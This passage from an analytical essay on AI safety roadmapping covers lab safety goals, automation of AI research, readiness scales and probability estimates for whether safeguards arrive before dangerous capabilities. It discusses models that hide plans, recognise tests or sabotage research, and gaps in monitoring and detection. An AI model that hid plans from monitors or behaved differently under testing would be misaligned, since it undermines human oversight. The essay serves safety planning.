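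OpenAI measures automation by giving its agents real research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

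In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

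These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three companies. Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent describe what AI does, while METR's estimate describes what the company gains from it. A model can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much if people still have to decide what to build and check the results.

OpenAI has said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its Preparedness Framework, like DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, ties safeguards to capability levels instead of dates. Neither company appears to publish a list of dated safety goals like Anthropic's, though OpenAI plans to finish replacing its encryption in the first half of 2027.

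A safeguard tied to a capability is due when the capability arrives, even if that is earlier than anyone expected. A fixed date gives staff time to work towards the goal, but they may need the safeguard before or after that date. Anthropic kept its January and July 2027 deadlines after the acceleration had begun to show in its own data.

### Which goals came first

The answer depends partly on when the capability arrived. Anthropic may have reached a doubled pace by mid-July, and decided in November that it had met its threshold. By mid-July it had finished its report on data retention, started its two security projects and published policy proposals. None of these useful preparations was a safety tool that had passed a test.

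By November Anthropic had added the automated jailbreak finder, which had passed the test the company set in February. The tool was therefore ahead counting from November but behind counting from July. It is only loosely connected to automated research. Stopping jailbreaks matters more when models are more capable, but this tool searches for ways to get weapons advice, not for agents that sabotage research or insiders who tamper with training.

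The goals most relevant to the dangers of automated research were behind on either date. Anthropic's January goal is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats from people and AI systems. Its monitor already covered every agent action in August, but the goal is broader, and nobody outside the company knows how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Security for model weights was further behind, because the main work was not due until eight months after Anthropic decided it had crossed the threshold.

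Anthropic could answer that a doubled pace is only an early warning and that full automation is the greater danger. If Todd's extrapolation is right, the monitoring due in January would be ready before Claude leads most of the research, and the security work would finish at about the same time. The January goals could plausibly still serve much of their purpose. But this would not justify delaying the security work, because an agent that can speed up research this much is already worth stealing.

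### What a self-graded plan can prove

Because the roadmap sets dates and the log records changes, anyone can see that Anthropic moved the isolated-network study and retired the alignment goal, and can compare the old wording with the new. In July, for instance, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public Constitution from 90 days after an internal revision to 90 days after deploying a model trained on that revision. The company called this a clarification, but it also allows more time.

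A count of finished goals is much weaker evidence. Anthropic could truthfully report that it met most of its goals before early 2027 even if the monitoring were late and the broad security work unfinished. Anthropic also decides when it has "broadly achieved" a goal, and it used that label for a network study that mostly omitted physical security.

One reason to want a second opinion on automated research is that METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that most public information about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves.

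Under Anthropic's policy, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy requires a fuller outside review when a Risk Report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Risk Reports must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. The next report is due by February 2027, soon after the January deadlines, so outside reviewers may be able to judge the monitoring. But because Anthropic based its November decision on future models, it could still conclude that the models in that report don't require the fuller review.

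## Roadmapping methods that could make the ordering explicit

Anthropic's roadmap gives each safety goal a date but mostly doesn't tie it to a particular dangerous capability. A team can therefore meet its deadline after the capability it needed to prepare for has already arrived. Other industries have methods for planning technologies that depend on one another, and a few researchers have tried to do something similar for AI.

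### Layered roadmaps

Motorola developed technology roadmapping in the 1970s to coordinate its research with its product plans (Phaal, 2020, *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*). The first roadmap it published covered car radios and looked ten years ahead. *Collaborative technology roadmapping* (Phaal, Farrukh and Probert, 2004) describes the most flexible kind, a chart with time along one axis and layers showing what the market needs, the products that would meet those needs, and the technologies those products require.

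For AI safety, the top layer could show dangerous capabilities, the middle layer the safeguards each one requires, and the bottom layer the research and tests those safeguards depend on. A planner could read down from a capability to see what has to start now, or up from a research project to see its deadline. The capability dates would have to be wide ranges. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists company leaders' stated dates for fully automated AI research, which run from mid-2027 to 2035.

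Phaal also describes a packaging company whose central laboratory developed technologies that the business units didn't use. Staff from both sides drew roadmaps together, compared them with the laboratory's existing projects, and moved money to the gaps. AI developers can also leave their tools unused. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning but didn't run them on the hacking tests.

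Workshops like these are good at producing agreement, which can be a weakness if the group is wrong. Motorola required a "minority report" with each roadmap so that dissenters could record their view. AI safety could use the same rule, since experts disagree about both which tools matter and when capabilities will arrive.

### Maps of what depends on what

A layered roadmap depends on the links between its layers, and early maps of AI had few. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) follows an imaginary company through three scenarios: a race in which it deploys general AI before making sure the AI is safe, a race with more attention to safety, and a gradual transition from narrower systems. It colour-codes the outcomes, but it has no dates and doesn't specify which safety work must come before which ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety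 Research Landscape* shows how research topics relate to one another, which helps newcomers but doesn't show which topics are urgent.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to map how AI milestones depend on one another. Researchers ask experts which milestones lie between current AI and some event of concern. The experts draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A allows further progress on B, and they settle disagreements through discussion and, if necessary, a vote. They then look for "canaries", milestones that give early warning because they unlock many others or because a later milestone can't be reached without them.

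Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the route to human-level AI, but can describe the limits of the methods they use every day. A psychologist can point out human abilities that machines lack.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, but drew the arrows themselves, so they didn't test the group discussion that they consider the method's main value. They identified three canaries from the map: representing the world in separate parts that a system can recombine, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things that aren't directly visible,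 such as intentions.

It is hard to tell whether these were good warnings. On the map, the ability to represent the world in separate parts underlies grammar and mathematical reasoning, and AI models have since become very good at both. But there is no agreed test of when models gained the underlying ability, or whether they needed it, and an ability can't serve as a canary if nobody can measure it.

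More recent interviews produced milestones that are easier to observe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that coding ability came up most often, and that several researchers would watch METR's time horizons. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have already informally reported a factor of about 12, which passes that threshold, though the measure is loose.

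Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) uses a stricter kind of link. A precursory capability is a skill a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, arranges these skills in zones that run from basic abilities to "red lines". It wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursory skill as soon as they find it, before release. Developers could also use these skills as finer-grained tripwires in their safety policies.

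If a dangerous capability requires a certain skill, a model that lacks the skill can't have the capability. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on this reasoning, and the outside reviewers objected that one of the skills might not be necessary. Developers have to look for other routes to the same harm before relying on a precursor skill.

Simple arrows also can't show when items matter only in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes two agents that each hold one of the two ingredients for a forbidden goal. Each looks safe alone, but together they can reach the goal. The paper proposes arrows that start from a set of items and apply only when all of them are present. Safety tools need such arrows too. Schulz's proposed safety case, for example, fails if any of its essential conditions fails.

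The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has built a more detailed "technology tree" for AI systems that cooperate safely with people and one another. It divides five goals, including aligned agents and privacy-preserving collaboration, into the technical capabilities they need. For each capability, it lists the problems blocking it, possible solutions, and the groups working on them. This can help a funder find a neglected problem. But the tree starts from what people want to build rather than the dangers they have to anticipate, so it doesn't show which unfinished tools are late.

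### Grading how ready a tool is

The chip industry published its first shared roadmap in 1992. A later edition, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003), had 936 participants and sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It listed what chip technology would have to achieve over the next 15 years and marked each requirement to show whether anyone knew how to meet it. The last column below applies the same marks to safety tools discussed earlier.

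| Mark | Meaning for chip makers | Comparable safety tool in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White | A solution is known and engineers are refining it | Filters against help with non-novel biological weapons |
| Yellow | A solution is known | Post-quantum encryption, which most organisations still have to install |
| Interim | A workaround is good enough to start production | Chain-of-thought monitoring, while models reason in readable text |
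| Red | No solution is known with reasonable confidence | Reliable detection of plans that a model never writes down |

Chip makers called the red area the "Red Brick Wall". The roadmap warns readers not to treat red numbers as targets, because people tended to assume anything on the roadmap would happen. The industry expected to meet some red requirements eventually, perhaps late, and never to meet others, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end.

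A red mark on an AI roadmap would not stop development by itself, unless someone had made the missing safety tool a condition for proceeding. Nobody can sell a chip that nobody knows how to make, but a developer can train and use a stronger model without any way to detect its plans. Workarounds are also riskier in AI, because a poor monitor can endanger people outside the company, while a poor interim process mostly wastes the chip maker's own money.

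*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes close to this kind of marking. It rates the technological readiness of 35 measures that could help governments halt dangerous AI work. It rates 15 as high, 12 as medium and 8 as low, where low means that no working prototype exists. It also shows whether each of five plans requires, may require or would only benefit from each measure. Most of the plans rely on at least one low-readiness measure, such as chips that can verify their own location.

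Their readiness ratings need to specify which capability each safety tool is ready for, and they don't. Outside evaluations of AI models get a high rating because there is no technological hurdle to setting them up. That is true, but METR's tests still ran out of hard enough tasks a few months later.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* are a finer scale with nine levels. At level 1, scientists have reported the basic principles. Level 3 requires a proof of concept, level 5 a test of components in a relevant environment, and level 7 a prototype that works in the real environment. A technology reaches level 9 only after a successful mission. Each level has an exit criterion, usually documented test results that agree with predictions, so using a tool isn't enough to move it up.

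By that standard, Anthropic's method for translating a model's internal activity into text is still at an early level for finding hidden goals, because it usually missed a planted one, even though the company has used it on frontier models before release. Safety tools can also move back down the scale, because a monitor that worked on one model may miss much more when used on the next, whereas a valve that worked on one spacecraft will probably work on a similar one.

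An average score can hide a serious weakness. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) rates military AI on five dimensions, including testing, oversight and operator preparation, and treats a low score on one of them as a possible reason not to deploy. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) likewise limits a system's overall readiness when one dimension, such as data quality, is weak. Under either rule, full monitoring coverage would not make up for an unknown detection rate.

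Technologies that work on their own can also fail to work together. *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) describes a nine-level scale for the connections between technologies. At level 3, two technologies can exchange data that both can interpret. Many projects stop there because engineers assume the job is finished, but level 4 requires checking that the data received matches the data sent, and level 7 requires the connection to meet the system's needs. One of the test cases was NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999 after one team's software supplied figures in imperial units to software that expected metric ones.

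OpenAI's slow response to the July 2026 attack was partly a failure of this kind, and rating its monitors and its security team separately would not have revealed it. But the integration scale is not yet in routine use. The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) reports on a workshop whose participants were still assessing whether the scale could help get technology to soldiers faster.

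### A worked example of arriving in time

Critical-path analysis, which industrial engineers developed in the 1950s, finds the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence. That chain determines the earliest date the project can finish. Tasks outside it have slack, meaning they can slip a little without delaying the project.

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants a tool that detects hidden plans. Building it takes nine months, and during that time the team also spends five months training test models with hidden goals. A blind audit then takes three months, and fixing and retesting the tool takes two. The critical path is 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 months. The test models have four months of slack, so producing them faster would not finish the tool sooner.

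Suppose forecasters expect agents that can reliably hide such plans in 10 months. Both dates are uncertain, with standard deviations of six months for the tool and four for the capability. That puts the tool between months 8 and 20 about two times in three, and the capability between months 6 and 14. If the dates are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), then:

P(tool comes first) = Φ((10 − 14) / √(6² + 4²)) = Φ(−0.55) ≈ 29%

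Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the number in brackets. If the team finishes the tool four months earlier, the expected dates match and the chance rises to 50 percent. It could do this by building the tool in five months instead of nine, but then the test models would have no slack either.

For a 90 percent chance with the same uncertainty, the team would need to expect to finish about nine months before the capability arrives, which here means finishing within a month. A team that wants to be confident of finishing in time therefore has to start much earlier than the average forecast suggests.

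The chance falls further if a safeguard needs several tools. The table assumes that the tools have the same expected date and uncertainty, and that their dates are independent.

| Tools that must all come first | Each expected in 14 months | Each expected in 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 50% |
| Two | 12% | 30% |
| Three | 6% | 20% |

If the three tools' chances were independent, a 29 percent chance for each would give only about a 2 percent chance that all three are ready before the capability arrives. The true figure is higher because the tools share a deadline, so a delay in the capability gives all of them more time. Even so, if each tool has an even chance of being ready in time, all three will be ready only one time in five.

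This is a known problem in project planning. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) explains that a classic extension of critical-path analysis gives biased estimates when several chains are almost equally long or when tasks share resources. In the example, the last of three 14-month tools would arrive after about 19 months on average, because any of the three could run late. Shared staff can add to the delay, as when Anthropic postponed its network study to work on other security goals.

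The tool's date may also depend on AI progress. If faster progress tended to bring forward both the tool and the capability, with a correlation of 0.5 between their dates, the chance that a single tool arrives before the capability would fall from 29 to 22 percent. A tool expected after the capability comes first when it is early and the capability is late, and the correlation makes that combination less likely. AI help improves the odds only if it speeds up the tool by more than the capability.

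### A first version of the map

The table below collects the verdicts from earlier sections so that people could update them. The entry on interpretability agrees with Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which said the field seemed "very far" from providing the confidence needed for a major part of a safety argument.

| Safety tool | Capability it must precede | Required test | Current state | Next sign to watch |
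|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of long software tasks | Agents that can do days of skilled work | Measure a new model within the range of the tasks | Behind since February 2026 | Whether METR's November tasks can separate the next models |
| Tests of disposition | Models that recognise tests | Match behaviour in real use, even when the model suspects a test | Behind | A comparison of test results with monitored use |
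| Interpretability of planning | Agents that hide a plan over a long task | Find planted goals in a current model at error rates set in advance | Behind since July 2026 | Published rates of misses and false alarms |
| Oversight of long-running agents | Agents that can cause harm for days across several systems | Catch and stop harmful actions planted by a red team | Behind; coverage is much better, detection unproven | A published detection rate and time to stop |
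| Safeguards against non-novel biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic training | Withstand red-teaming wherever the model runs | Probably ahead in mid-2025, with gaps on contractor platforms | An open-weight model past the threshold |
| Cyber safeguards and software repair | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Block attackers, and patch flaws as fast as people report them | Behind since February 2026 | A fall in the number of reported but unpatched flaws |
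| Security of model weights | Automated AI research | Withstand a state's routine attacks | Behind | An independent attack test, and Anthropic's July 2027 goal |

A fuller version would include a date range for each row, dependencies between tools, and any dissenting views. Even in this short version, several rows still need a published test result.

### Whether the comparison with chips holds

Chip makers agreed on what to build and which trend to sustain. Their roadmap assumed that smaller components would keep cutting the cost of each function, which had historically fallen by about 25 percent a year, and aimed to identify what the industry had to invent for that to continue. Safety researchers have no such trend, and they disagree even about how to measure general capability. They also disagree about what to build, since some want to explain models completely and others want monitors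 that work now.

The map can do without a trend because each row needs only a test, a capability and two dates. The chip roadmap also had to adapt when its trend became doubtful, and by 2003 it covered possible replacements for the standard kind of transistor, some of them exotic. But without a trend, nobody can plan AI safety 15 years ahead with any confidence. A useful plan could probably look only one or two years ahead, and work on any tool that takes longer to build would have to start before its capability had a credible date.

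Developers could also game the map. A company whose reputation or release date depended on moving a row from "behind" to "ahead" would have a reason to choose an easy test or tune its tool to the test cases. The best protection is for outsiders to set the test and the pass mark before the tool is finished, and to use cases the developer hasn't seen. That takes more work than a self-assessment, and the outsiders would need access that companies don't always give.

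A public map might also show attackers which safeguards are weak, and show companies in a race which ability would unlock the most progress. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that their method could speed up AI development by improving the field's plans, but they argue that the benefit of letting society prepare and debate in advance is probably greater. This is their judgement, and they don't demonstrate it. The chip industry offers some evidence that roadmaps can speed up development, since Phaal credits its roadmap with accelerating innovation.

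The same effect would be welcome for safety tools, so whoever keeps the map could publish the tools and tests in detail but describe dangerous capabilities only by what they would allow people to do, leaving out the research that leads to them. Apollo proposes that safety institutes protect information more strictly the closer it is to a red line. Anthropic and OpenAI handled their cryptographic findings in a similar way, though such secrecy makes a verdict harder for outsiders to check.

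Quantitative methods may also give a false sense of certainty about very broad questions, as Cremer and Whittlestone warn. The 29 percent in the example is only as reliable as its inputs. The calculation is more useful for comparing plans, for instance to see whether a team gains more by starting earlier or by designing a safeguard that needs two tools instead of three.

### Who could keep it

Phaal summarises lessons from a Dutch government study of 78 roadmapping projects that covered whole sectors. Industry should own an industry roadmap from the start or companies won't use it, and starting within an existing organisation is much easier. Decision makers have to be involved throughout, and someone has to monitor whether the roadmap has any effect.

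On those grounds the Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate, and Apollo suggests that it lead the first attempt to agree on precursors. But its members would then be judging their own safeguards. If an AI developer wrongly marks a problem as solved, it may find out only after someone outside the company has been harmed, whereas a chip maker would find out in its own factory.

Government safety institutes are better placed to give the verdicts. Britain's AISI already tests frontier models before release, and Apollo wants such institutes to receive and share early warnings. Developers could supply dates and evidence through the Forum, while the institutes set the tests and record the results. Standards bodies could take over tests once they are stable, but they usually work too slowly for tests that must change with each model.

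A map kept only by Western companies and governments would leave out Chinese developers, whose open-weight models affect how long some safeguards last. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as Meta and Korea's safety institute. This group might be able to agree on tests, but it would be less suited to deciding what happens when a model fails one, because the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers technical research and excludes policy.

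Keeping the map current would be harder than making it. The chip industry fully revised its roadmap in 2001 and 2003, and an update in between changed more than 100 tables. METR's January 2026 tasks were nearly saturated after five weeks. A small permanent staff with access to unreleased systems would have to reassess an AI map whenever a developer begins using a significantly stronger model.
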